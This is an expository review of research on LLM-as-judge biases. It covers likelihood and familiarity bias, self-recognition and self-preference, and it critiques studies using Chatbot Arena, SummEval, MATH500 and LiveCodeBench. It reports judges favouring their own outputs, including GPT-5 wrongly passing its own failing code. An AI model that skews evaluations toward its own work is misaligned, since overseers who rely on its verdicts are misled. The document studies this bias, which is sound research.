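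If probability measured quality, the best text would be the most probable one. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tested this with GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters. They had it continue the openings of web pages using several decoding methods and produced 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, while beam search keeps several candidate texts to find the one that is most probable overall. Pure sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Nucleus sampling, which they proposed, does the same but first discards the least likely tokens.

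| Source of text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a repetition loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Beam search produced text that was far more predictable than human writing, at 0.39 nats per token against 2.52, and much of it was useless. One passage about unicorns repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable, so the loop was unlikely to stop. Pure sampling had the opposite fault, and its text became incoherent.

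The human text was already less probable than what beam search found, so a better search would not have helped. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so they keep choosing words that are less expected but more informative. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) reports that human writers routinely use words that rank low in a model's predictions, including some that common sampling methods exclude.

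There is also a statistical reason, which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains with a biased coin. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. But that sequence has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of occurring, so nearly every sequence contains some tails. Similarly, a text made up entirely of the most likely words is the most probable single text, but it is very unusual.

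Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how human ratings change across the whole range of model likelihoods. They had 146 crowdworkers rate 100 GPT-2 continuations with widely varying probabilities on a five-point scale. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern they call the likelihood trap. For one prompt, about a company's phone menu, they show gibberish at −229, a sensible continuation at −86 and a near-copy of the prompt at −23. If the rated texts had 30 tokens each, as in the paper's main experiment, the turning point corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. The turning point is approximate because only 100 texts were rated.

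Ordinary sampling rarely reached the trap, because fewer than 0.5% of the model's samples were more probable than the turning point. Among the rest, more predictable text was better on average, so a judge would have been right to prefer it somewhat. The stories that lost coherence when Nik Khah and Bahreini raised the sampling temperature fit this pattern.

In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) tried to explain where the turning point lies. They proposed that text seems human when its total surprise is close to the model's entropy, which is the average surprise of texts sampled from the model. Text with much more surprise would be hard to process, and text with much less would be dull. They generated stories with GPT-2 and news summaries with BART, using several decoding methods, and collected ratings from five people for each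 of more than 3,000 texts. They estimated the entropy for each prompt or article from 100 model samples.

The human-written text and the three best-rated machine texts for each prompt fell within one standard deviation of the entropy more often than random samples did. Texts inside that range also had higher average ratings than texts outside it. The worst-rated texts were mostly too predictable, but the sample contained many predictable texts because several of the decoding methods are designed to produce probable text. Raters judged the stories only on fluency and naturalness, so the result may not extend to plot or originality.

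Training on human preferences complicates the relation further. In the standard account of that training, which Tan and colleagues use, the tuned model's probability q for a text y depends on the original model's probability p and a reward r, a learned estimate of how much people would like the text:

log q(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

Here β controls how far training can move the model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In a large enough collection of samples from the tuned model, the average of log q is near a constant. The sum of the averages of log p and r/β is therefore nearly constant too, so if one collection's average log p is 2 nats lower than another's, its average r/β is about 2 higher. Tan and colleagues found this trade-off in real tuned models. It applies to collections rather than single texts, and to how predictable the text is to the original model rather than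 the tuned one. Perplexity computed with a raw pretrained model could therefore relate to quality differently than perplexity computed with the judge itself.

Newer work on factual and mathematical answers also finds that the relation between likelihood and quality varies. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) sorted sampled answers into ten groups by log-probability. For the pretrained model Qwen3-8B-Base, likelier groups were almost always more accurate on the mathematics problems in MATH500. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the correlation between log-probability and accuracy was often strongly negative for pretrained models and slightly positive for models with further training. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) concludes that it is better to use probability to filter out bad answers than to maximize it. A judge's preference for predictable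 text could therefore be sound on one task and harmful on another.

### Measuring likelihood bias

When a judge writes a score, that score doesn't have to follow the text's probability, and the prompt usually asks the judge to consider something else. In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) asked whether probability affects such scores anyway. They define likelihood bias as a judge's tendency to overrate high-likelihood text and underrate low-likelihood text compared with human ratings. This is the excess claim described earlier.

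Their measure has three steps:

1. The likelihood score of a text is its log-probability given the task description and the input.
2. The unfairness score is the judge's rating minus the human rating, after rescaling both sets of ratings to the same mean and range.
3. The bias score is the Spearman correlation between the two across all texts, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1.

A score of 1 would mean that the judge's overrating increased in perfect step with likelihood, and 0 would mean no such relation. The judge's rating was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. For example, a judge that gives 3 a probability of 0.2, 4 a probability of 0.5 and 5 a probability of 0.3 has a rating of 4.1.

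The first task was data-to-text, in which a system turns structured facts into English sentences. Its dataset, WebNLG+, has 2,846 outputs with human ratings on five criteria. The second task was grammatical error correction, with 4,221 outputs rated for grammar and fluency. Ohi and colleagues used a fifth of each dataset for testing. The judges were GPT-3.5 and Llama2-13B, both now several generations old. OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed for GPT-3.5, so the study used Llama2-13B's instead.

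Each prompt included eight scored examples. In the table below, "random" is the bias score when Ohi and colleagues chose the examples at random, and "selected" is the bias score when they chose them to reduce the bias.

| Task | Criterion | GPT-3.5, random | GPT-3.5, selected | Llama2-13B, random | Llama2-13B, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | Text structure | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
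| Data-to-text | Relevance | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Data-to-text | Fluency | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Data-to-text | Correctness | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Data-to-text | Data coverage | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Data-to-text | Overall | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Grammar correction | Grammar | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Grammar correction | Fluency | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
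| Grammar correction | Overall | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

With random examples, every bias score was positive. In data-to-text, both judges showed more bias on relevance and data coverage, which depend on the input, than on fluency and text structure, which depend on the output alone. Ohi and colleagues suggest that likelihood is a better guide to how well a sentence reads than to whether it includes all the facts. If so, the wording of a sentence was influencing the judges' ratings of its content. The highest score in the table, GPT-3.5's 0.46 for grammar, doesn't fit this pattern neatly.

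GPT-3.5 was more biased than Llama2-13B on every criterion, even though the probabilities came from Llama2-13B. This suggests a preference for text that is predictable in general, but GPT-3.5's own probabilities might have shown a stronger relation.

### Correcting the judge with its own mistakes

The repair changes only the eight examples in the prompt. Ohi and colleagues rescaled the likelihood and unfairness scores to run from −1 to 1 with an average of 0, added the two scores for each training text and took the absolute value of the sum. A text with 0.8 for likelihood and 0.6 for unfairness gets 1.4, while one with 0.8 and −0.6 gets 0.2. The highest totals go to high-likelihood texts that the judge greatly overrated and low-likelihood texts that it greatly underrated. Ohi and colleagues used these texts as the examples, with human ratings in place of the judge's.

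Bias fell in 12 of the 14 combinations of judge and criterion. Six of these drops were significant, all in data-to-text. Agreement with human ratings also mostly improved. In data-to-text, the correlation between GPT-3.5's overall ratings and the human ones rose significantly, from 0.48 to 0.58, and Llama2-13B's rose from 0.40 to 0.46. In grammar correction, the correlation rose from 0.45 to 0.52 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.48 to 0.52 for Llama2-13B, but these gains were not significant.

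Agreement with human ratings can improve for reasons other than reduced bias. On data-to-text fluency, GPT-3.5's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.55 while its bias score also rose slightly. The selected examples were all cases the judge had scored very inaccurately, and correcting large errors might improve agreement regardless of what caused them. A better comparison would have used equally large errors unrelated to likelihood.

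Ohi and colleagues illustrate the repair with the output "The Motor sport of Vision is in Fawkham", generated from data that place an organization called MotorSport Vision in that village. It ranked 541st of 568 test outputs in likelihood. People gave it 85 out of 100, and Llama2-13B gave it 2.46 out of 5 before the repair and 4.32 after. Ohi and colleagues attribute the human raters' deduction to the space in "Motor sport". The repair brought the judge closer to the human raters, but that is an improvement only where the raters are right. Here the judge's original score is arguably more sensible, because the sentence also garbles the organization's name and reads oddly.

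### Familiar summaries

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found a similar pattern in GPT-4's ratings of news summaries. They used SummEval, a dataset in which experts rated 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 articles on four criteria. They grouped the summaries by rating and used a version of GPT-3 to calculate each group's average perplexity.

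| Criterion | GPT-4 rating of 2 | GPT-4 rating of 5 | Expert rating of 2 | Expert rating of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.15 | 5.34 | 6.80 | 6.36 |
| Consistency with the article | 7.61 | 6.06 | 7.42 | 6.43 |
| Fluency | 7.45 | 6.01 | 7.71 | 6.39 |
| Relevance | 7.53 | 5.51 | 7.14 | 6.26 |

Experts also gave higher ratings to more predictable summaries, but the difference was usually smaller than for GPT-4. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 for coherence had an average perplexity 2.81 lower than those it rated 2, while the gap for the experts was 0.44. For fluency, the gaps were nearly equal, at 1.44 for GPT-4 and 1.32 for the experts. This is consistent with the lower bias that Ohi and colleagues found for fluency in data-to-text.

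Stureborg and colleagues call the pattern familiarity bias and cite Zajonc's work on mere exposure. Zajonc controlled how often people saw each item, but Stureborg and colleagues only sorted existing summaries. GPT-4's ratings also varied with the perplexity of the source article. The source articles for summaries it rated 2 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.32, compared with 6.51 for those it rated 5. For the experts' ratings, the averages were almost the same (7.67 and 7.63). GPT-4 may have rated some summaries lower because the articles were harder for it to process, and a summary of an unusual article is likely to be less predictable too.

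Differences in how strictly each rater used the scale could exaggerate the contrast. If GPT-4 gave fewer 5s than the experts, its top group would be more selective and could differ more in perplexity, even without any special preference for familiar text. Stureborg and colleagues note that experts mostly rated consistency 4 or 5, while GPT-4 often gave lower scores. Comparing equal shares of summaries from the top and bottom of each rater's ranking would remove this problem.

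### Human ratings as a control

Both studies treat human ratings as the score a text deserves, but human raters disagree. On SummEval, the experts' ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.659, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Repeated ratings by GPT-4 agreed with one another even less, at 0.587.

Noise in human ratings can make an unbiased judge look biased. Suppose that a judge measures true quality perfectly, that human ratings correlate with quality at 0.7, and that likelihood correlates with quality at 0.5. If a researcher scales both sets of ratings to equal spread, the human ratings rise less steeply with quality because part of their spread is noise. The judge then seems to overrate good texts, and because good texts also tend to be more likely, it gets a bias score of about 0.19.

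This is a poor explanation of GPT-3.5's results. Even if GPT-3.5 had been a perfect judge, likelihood would have had to correlate with true quality at about 0.75 to produce its overall score of 0.38 on data-to-text. Noise in the judge's own ratings would have the opposite effect and hide some of a real bias, as would a preference for familiar text among the human raters.

Neither study changed a text's likelihood while holding its other properties fixed, so neither can show that predictability caused the scores. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that a common cause could make text both easier to predict and more highly rated.

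Length is one possible explanation, but it would have affected the two studies differently. Ohi and colleagues used the log-probability of the whole output, which tends to be lower for longer texts. Stureborg and colleagues computed perplexity on the summary without the article, so longer summaries probably scored as more predictable. A preference for long text could therefore have inflated the result for GPT-4 but would have reduced the bias scores for GPT-3.5 and Llama2-13B, so it is unlikely to explain both findings.

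### Later models

Wang and colleagues applied the same bias score to newer models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.40 for summaries and from 0.21 to 0.46 for translations. But they used the log-likelihood itself as the rating, as BARTScore does, instead of prompting the model for one, so much of the bias is built in. If the log-likelihoods and human ratings have equal spreads, a likelihood metric that correlates at 0.5 with human ratings gets a bias score of 0.5 by arithmetic alone.

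Their remedy uses a second, smaller model. For each token, it subtracts a tenth of the small model's probability from the large model's, then takes the logarithm of the absolute difference. Compared with using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model alone, pairing it with a 3-billion-parameter one reduced the bias score from 0.38 to 0.24 for summaries and from 0.35 to 0.14 for translations. The average correlation with human ratings of summaries rose from 0.46 to 0.50.

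*Fairness or Fluency?* tested M-Prometheus-14B, a newer judge that does answer a prompt, and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between the difference in log-perplexity and the judge's preference. The test used answers in different languages, with one correct and one incorrect answer in each pair, so it does not replicate either study. Wataoka and colleagues came closer to a replication by comparing judges with people on pairs of chatbot answers sorted by perplexity.

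## Chatbot Arena answers compared by perplexity

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. LMSYS (2023), the group behind the site, released 33,000 of these conversations, dating from April to June 2023, along with the votes. In a paper from October 2024, revised in June 2025, Wataoka and colleagues used this data to test whether model judges favor their own answers more than people do, and whether perplexity explains any such preference.

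The judges were eight chatbots whose own answers appear in the dataset. Two were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The other six were open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: Koala, Dolly, StableLM, OpenAssistant's version of Pythia and two sizes of Vicuna. Each judge compared answers in both orders to reduce position bias. All eight models are several generations old.

### Self-preference measured against human votes

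The measure of self-preference adapts equal opportunity, a definition of fairness from research on automated decisions. A lender's model satisfies this definition if it approves the same share of creditworthy applicants in every group. Here the groups are the judge's own answers and other models' answers, and a human vote takes the place of creditworthiness:

bias = agreement rate when voters preferred the judge's own answer − agreement rate when voters preferred another model's answer

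The agreement rate is the share of those comparisons in which the judge preferred the same answer as the voter. A judge scores 0 if it agrees with voters equally often whether or not it wrote the answer they preferred.

Voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them (0.945). They preferred the other model's answer in 278 comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed in 118 (about 0.425). GPT-4's bias, the difference between these shares, was 0.520, the highest of the eight judges. Vicuna-13B came second. A few judges had slightly negative scores, meaning they agreed with voters a little more often when another model had won.

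The counts behind GPT-4's bias score of 0.520 can also suggest much milder favoritism. Voters chose GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons, or 87.6%. If every verdict named a winner, GPT-4 chose its own answer in 2,012 of them, or 89.9%. It disagreed with the voters 160 times in its own favor and 108 times against itself. If those 268 disagreements had split evenly, GPT-4 would have chosen its own answers exactly as often as the voters did, but its bias score would still have been 0.41, because 134 disagreements are a small share of the 1,960 comparisons in which voters chose GPT-4's answer but nearly half of the 278 in which they chose the other answer.

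Ordinary mistakes could produce the whole score. Suppose that GPT-4's answer was truly better in 94.4% of the comparisons, that voters picked the worse answer 7.7% of the time, and that GPT-4 did so 5.1% of the time. If these mistakes were independent and unrelated to who wrote the answers, they would give almost exactly the counts above. Many of the 278 votes against GPT-4 would then be voters' errors, and GPT-4 would have been right to disagree with them.

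Error rates of this size are plausible. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement rate of 81% to 82% between human raters on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions. If raters err independently, that rate implies that each is wrong about 10% of the time. The measure cannot distinguish favoritism from noise when one model wins nearly all its comparisons, so it cannot establish whether GPT-4 was impartial.

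Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* and name the Chatbot Arena study among those it affects. A model that answers a question badly may also judge answers to it badly. It will then sometimes vote for its own inferior answer, but it might vote for another model's inferior answer just as often.

To check, they took comparisons that a judge's own answer should have lost and replaced that answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. They did this for 37,448 comparisons across reproductions of four earlier studies, not including the Chatbot Arena one. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. With news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, GPT-4 gave its own losing summaries an average probability of 49.2%, 17.8 points lower than it gave other models' losing summaries.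 That result comes from only 59 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which ones had lost.

Some self-preference remains after this kind of control. In the same experiments, Llama 3.3 70B still favored its own wrong answers by 23.3 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measured how much more often a judge preferred a given model's answers than human raters did, then subtracted the same excess for six unrelated judges. GPT-4o-mini favored its own answers by 10.0 points on this measure, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.4 to 11.5. There is therefore some self-preference that perplexity might explain, but probably much less than GPT-4's 0.520 suggests.

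### Sorting the pairs by perplexity

For the perplexity test, Wataoka and colleagues had each judge compute the perplexity of both answers in a pair, then sorted the pairs into bins by the difference. In each bin they compared how often the judge preferred an answer with how often the human voters did, which gives one curve for the judge and one for the voters. If the judge's curve rises more steeply as an answer becomes more predictable relative to its rival, the judge favors predictable text more than the voters do.

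Ohi and colleagues had also compared judges with people, but the Chatbot Arena data cover open-ended conversation, and each open model's own perplexities can be used.

OpenAI did not provide the probabilities for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which left six judges. The table shows each judge's result beside a simpler measure of self-preference that doesn't use the votes. This measure is how often the judge preferred its own answers minus how often it preferred other models' answers.

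| Judge | Preference for own answers, ignoring quality | Favored predictable answers more than voters did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.749 | No perplexity data |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.382 | Yes |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.191 | No perplexity data |
| Koala-13B | 0.175 | Yes |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.052 | Yes |
| OpenAssistant Pythia-12B | 0.006 | Yes |
| StableLM-7B | −0.032 | No |
| Dolly-12B | −0.069 | No |

The simpler measure partly reflects who wrote good answers, so GPT-4's 0.749 is not evidence of bias by itself. (The counts given earlier would imply about 0.80. The difference may come from comparisons that voters called a tie, which the simpler measure can include.)

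Wataoka and colleagues also tested judges from Meta's Llama family. Llama 2 and later models favored low-perplexity answers significantly more than voters did, so the pattern did not depend on the oldest chatbots in the dataset. However, even Llama 3 is far behind current judges.

Errors in the human votes can exaggerate a judge's bias, as can errors in the ratings that Ohi and colleagues used. If the more predictable answer is truly better in 80% of the pairs in one bin, a judge that is always right chooses it 80% of the time, while voters who err in 10% of pairs choose it 74% of the time.

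This is a poor explanation for a model like Vicuna-7B. Its own mistakes should have flattened its curve, probably more than the voters' mistakes flattened theirs. If the weak judges had picked at random when they did not understand an answer, they would not have favored predictable text.

They may instead have relied on some easily detected feature that tends to accompany low perplexity. This is most plausible for Vicuna and Koala, because their developers trained them partly on conversations with ChatGPT. Answers in ChatGPT's style would therefore have been predictable to them, and they could have favored the style itself rather than its predictability. Length could be another such feature. A weak judge with few other ways to tell good answers from bad ones might rely on these features more than a capable judge would, so the size of the effect in these models is a poor guide to its size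 in a strong one.

### From predictable text to self-preference

The paper's best-known conclusion, that perplexity is the "essence" of self-preference, is based on comparing judges' preferences for their own answers and for other models' answers. When the difference in perplexity was similar, judges preferred the more predictable answer whether or not they had written it. Every judge also assigned lower average log-perplexity to its own answers than to other models' answers.

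Together, these findings suggest that a judge could favor its own answers because it finds them more predictable, without recognizing them as its own. For example, a judge might pick the more predictable of two equally good answers 65% of the time, whoever wrote them. If its own answer is the more predictable one in 90% of pairs, it will choose its own answer in 62% of them (0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35).

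Wataoka and colleagues make their causal claim most directly in the abstract of the workshop version, where they write that the bias occurs because a model's own outputs have lower perplexity. The Chatbot Arena results do not establish this, but the explanation is coherent and other researchers could test it. If it is correct, a judge should favor text it didn't write as much as its own when both are equally predictable.

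GPT-4 is the largest gap in the evidence because it had by far the highest self-preference score, but nobody could check whether its verdicts tracked its perplexities. Among the judges with perplexity data, only Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B chose their own answers much more often than other models' answers. OpenAssistant's model favored predictable text more than voters did, but it chose its own answers about as often as other models' answers. That could still be self-preference if its own answers were worse, but this result is a weak basis for explaining GPT-4's behavior.

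If the judges were responding to a style that happened to be predictable to them, the curves for their own text and other text would also be similar, because authorship would add little information beyond perplexity. Wataoka and colleagues did not alter the answers, so their results cannot separate the effect of style from that of predictability.

Evidence from hiring is consistent with a general preference for model-written text. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, applied the same equal-opportunity idea to 2,245 résumés. Models rewrote only the summary at the top of each résumé, then judged their own version against the human one. After statistical controls for features such as length, vocabulary and overlap with the rest of the résumé, GPT-4o's bias toward its own version was above 0.80, equivalent to choosing it more than 90% of the time. GPT-4o showed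 no consistent preference for its own summaries over those by other models. If model-written prose is generally more predictable to a model than human prose, a preference for predictable text would produce this pattern, but so would a preference for polished business writing. Xu and colleagues did not use perplexity to separate the two explanations.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, challenged the familiarity explanation by removing the model's wording from the task. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each repeatedly chose 20 of 200 ready-made story elements, such as an event or a character described in one sentence. The same models then rated the sets from 1 to 7 without being told who had chosen them. Each model had recognizable habits, and a simple classifier identified the source of 50.7% of the sets,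 compared with 10% by chance.

Several judges gave higher raw scores to their own sets, but most other judges also gave those sets high scores. The average advantage for a judge's own sets was 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of each model's choices and the strictness of each judge, and excluding two judges whose scores barely varied. Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity should have produced an advantage, because a judge's own choices should be the most familiar to it.

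That argument depends on the untested assumption that a model assigns a high probability to sentences describing the story elements it often selects. This need not be true, especially when the sentences appear in random order. Without perplexity measurements, the experiment cannot show that a judge's own sets were more predictable to it. A later part of the experiment is harder to explain by perplexity alone. A set's average score was 0.43 points higher when it was labeled as the judge's own selection than when it was labeled as another model's, regardless of who had chosen it. The sentences were identical, so a belief about authorship can evidently shift a score by itself.

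The Chatbot Arena comparisons did not label which model wrote each answer, so a judge would have had to infer authorship from the text. Later studies compared texts of similar perplexity to examine whether judges do this. In one such comparison, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found self-preference among the most predictable outputs on a coding benchmark.

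### GPT-4 and its response policies

Wataoka and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was favoring answers that followed its own response policies, such as how to handle a specialist topic or whether to state premises before answering. This fits poorly with their general explanation, that judges underrate text on subjects where their knowledge is limited. GPT-4 had the broadest knowledge of any judge in the study, so by that explanation it should have shown the least bias.

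Answers that follow a model's policies also tend to be predictable to it, but policy and predictability, as explanations for its verdicts, lead to different predictions. If policy determines the verdict, a caveat should help an answer even when it is strangely worded, and smooth, predictable wording should not make up for a missing caveat. If predictability determines the verdict, the reverse should hold. GPT-4's Chatbot Arena verdicts alone can't be used to test either prediction because they come without probabilities.

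*Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that response style affects self-preference, which falls when answers are given a more uniform style. This supports the idea that GPT-4 was responding to style, but it does not rule out an effect of perplexity, because rewriting two answers in one style probably also brings their perplexities closer together.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If a judge rewards answers that follow its own policies, a developer could specify in the prompt whether caveats and stated premises matter for the task. That would do little to reduce a preference for probable wording itself.

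### Giving a judge less weight on familiar text

As a remedy, Wataoka and colleagues propose using several judges and reducing the weight of any judge for which a particular text is unusually predictable. They did not test this idea. Suppose three judges score an answer 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, and the answer has very low perplexity for the judge that gave it 0.8. The plain average is 0.60. If that judge's weight falls from a third to a fifth and the others share the rest equally, the average becomes 0.56.

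Raw perplexities from different models are not comparable, so a practical version would have to measure how predictable a text is relative to what each judge normally sees. It would also need token probabilities from every judge, which rules out some commercial models. It can correct only a preference that the judges do not share. If the same answer is highly predictable to all three, reducing their weights by the same proportion leaves the average unchanged.

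The weighting rule could also discount good judgments. A correct proof may have low perplexity for a model that can follow the mathematics and high perplexity for weaker judges that cannot. The rule would then shift influence from the judge best able to check the proof to those least able. It makes most sense where low perplexity is a poor indicator of quality, such as in a choice between two competent answers in different styles.

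Combining judges can reduce bias even without using perplexity. *Arena-Hard*, an automatic benchmark for chatbots, originally relied on GPT-4-Turbo, which ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than people did and Anthropic's Claude models lower. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports that adding Gemini-1.5-Pro as a second judge reduced this bias. In résumé screening, Xu and colleagues took a majority vote among the main judge and smaller models that were worse at recognizing their own text. This and a separate remedy, an instruction to ignore where a résumé came from, reduced the preference for the judge's own summaries over human ones by 17% to 63%. A perplexity-weighted panel would have to do better than an ordinary panel of the same judges to justify the extra computation.

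## Whether judges still favor their own text when perplexity is matched

The main alternative to perplexity as an explanation for self-preference is self-recognition, in which a judge identifies a text as its own and favors it for that reason. If this is right, the judge should prefer its own text even when another model's text is equally predictable.

Predictability and self-recognition could also work together. Many programs that detect machine-written text use perplexity as a clue to authorship, and a judge might do the same, recognizing its own text because the text is predictable and then favoring it as its own. Misleading the judge about who wrote the text would then remove the preference, even though predictability had led to it.

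### Training judges to recognize their own summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested the recognition account on news summaries. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 summarize 1,000 articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which come with human-written summaries. They then showed each model its own summary beside another and asked, in separate prompts, which one was better and which one it had written.

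Without any extra training, GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could reliably distinguish its summaries only from those written by humans. Recognition was much weaker when the models saw one summary at a time, and GPT-4 nearly always answered that it had not written the text, even when it had.

Panickssery and colleagues next trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to answer the authorship question. After training on 500 articles, both were more than 90% accurate on new ones. Across the trained models, preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with their ability to recognize them. Training on one dataset had a similar effect on the other.

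This result is harder to explain if models favor their own text simply because it is more predictable to them. The training taught the models to answer "1" or "2" to a question about authorship, not to write summaries, so it would not obviously make their old summaries more predictable to them. But Panickssery and colleagues did not measure perplexity, and the models may have learned to make better use of a predictability signal they already had.

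As a control, Panickssery and colleagues trained other copies on unrelated questions, such as which summary was longer or contained more vowels. These copies fell on the same line relating recognition to preference as those trained on authorship. The researchers take this as evidence that side effects of training did not create the relationship. But the result could also weaken the claim that recognition causes preference. If training on vowel counts moves both together, both may depend on something else, such as how confidently a model chooses between two texts. A model that favors its own summary at 0.55 on both questions could move to 0.80 on both just by becoming more confident. Panickssery and colleagues describe their evidence as supporting the causal claim without fully establishing it.

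### How much self-preference is left to explain

Their experiment also did not establish which summaries deserved to win. A judge that writes better answers than its rivals ought to prefer them. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated justified from harmful self-preference by using tasks with checkable answers: mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and programming (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their answers with those of the same seven other models. From the pairs with exactly one correct answer, Chen and colleagues calculated two figures:

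justified share = correct choices of own answer / all choices of own answer

harmful rate = choices of own wrong answer / all pairs in which own answer was wrong

On MATH500, the largest Qwen model (72 billion parameters) had a justified share of 96.6% but a harmful rate of 86%. Both figures can be high because the model's own answer was seldom the wrong one. If a judge's own answer were right in 96 of 100 pairs, and it chose that answer in 94 of those and in three of the four pairs where it was wrong, its justified share would be 97% and its harmful rate 75%.

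Stronger models generally had higher harmful rates, most clearly on MATH500 and MMLU. A model may repeat its own mistake when it checks an answer, which could explain this pattern without predictability or recognition.

The control that Roytburg and colleagues used, a judge-quality baseline, tests for this. It measures bias as the difference between two probabilities:

surplus = p(vote for own losing answer) − p(vote for another model's losing answer)

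Against this baseline, 51% of the results that Roytburg and colleagues rechecked, each for one judge on one dataset, remained statistically significant. Qwen2.5-72B had a surplus of 20.0 percentage points on MATH500 and 19.3 on MMLU. Llama 3.2 3B had a surplus of −12.6 points on MMLU, so it favored its own wrong answers less than those of other models. The findings were similar when they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge.

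Only about a tenth of self-preference exceeds the baseline, which is a different measure from the 51% figure. Significance depends on the number of examples as well as the size of the effect. Qwen2.5-7B's surplus of 9.4 points on MATH500 narrowly missed the significance threshold with 29 examples, while Llama 3.1 8B's surplus of 1.0 point on MBPP+ met it with 107.

None of the results on the news summaries held up, since both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favored their own losing summaries less than those of other models. The judges in the best-known self-recognition experiment may therefore not have favored their own work unfairly before the extra training. The relationship that appeared after training still needs an explanation.

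The baseline does not show whether a judge favors its own answers because they are more predictable or because it recognizes them. Another model's losing answer is usually less predictable to the judge, and the judge also did not write it, so either difference could produce the surplus. Separating the two explanations requires comparing texts of similar perplexity.

### Comparing outputs with similar perplexity

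In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins made such a comparison for rubric-based grading, in which a judge decides whether a text meets each item on a list of criteria. They used three benchmarks:

- LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems. Each of 5,685 hidden tests became a criterion, and the judge had to say whether the code would pass.
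- IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as not using commas.
- HealthBench contains medical conversations with human-written criteria, many of them subjective. A majority vote of five models stood in for the correct verdict.

The bias measure starts from the criteria that a text fails and counts how often the judge marks them as met. It then compares this error rate for the judge's own texts with the rate for texts from unrelated models:

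self-preference ratio = error rate on own texts / average error rate on unrelated models' texts

Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrongly passed 29.7% of the LiveCodeBench tests that its own code failed and 16.6% of those that unrelated models' code failed. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 1.78, where 1 would mean no self-preference. GPT-5's rates were 38.0% and 1.9%, a ratio of about 20.

A strong model's failures may be subtler than other models', which would raise its ratio even if it didn't favor its own text. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was still between 5.5 and 12.3. But even when both models fail the same test, GPT-5's code may fail because of an error that GPT-5 is particularly bad at noticing.

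More reasoning does not consistently reduce self-preference, which suggests that the bias is not only a failure to check carefully. Chen and colleagues found that judges showed harmful self-preference less often when they reasoned before their verdicts. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their baseline, reasoning had an inconsistent effect, and Qwen models often became more biased. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 at its default setting to about 1.6 with reasoning turned on, while its overall accuracy rose from 84% to 92%.

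For the perplexity comparison, they used nine judges whose token probabilities were available. They sorted the outputs of all twelve models in the study into quarters by perplexity under each judge, then calculated the self-preference ratio within each quarter. Separately, they asked each judge whether it had written each output, and split the judge's own outputs by its answer.

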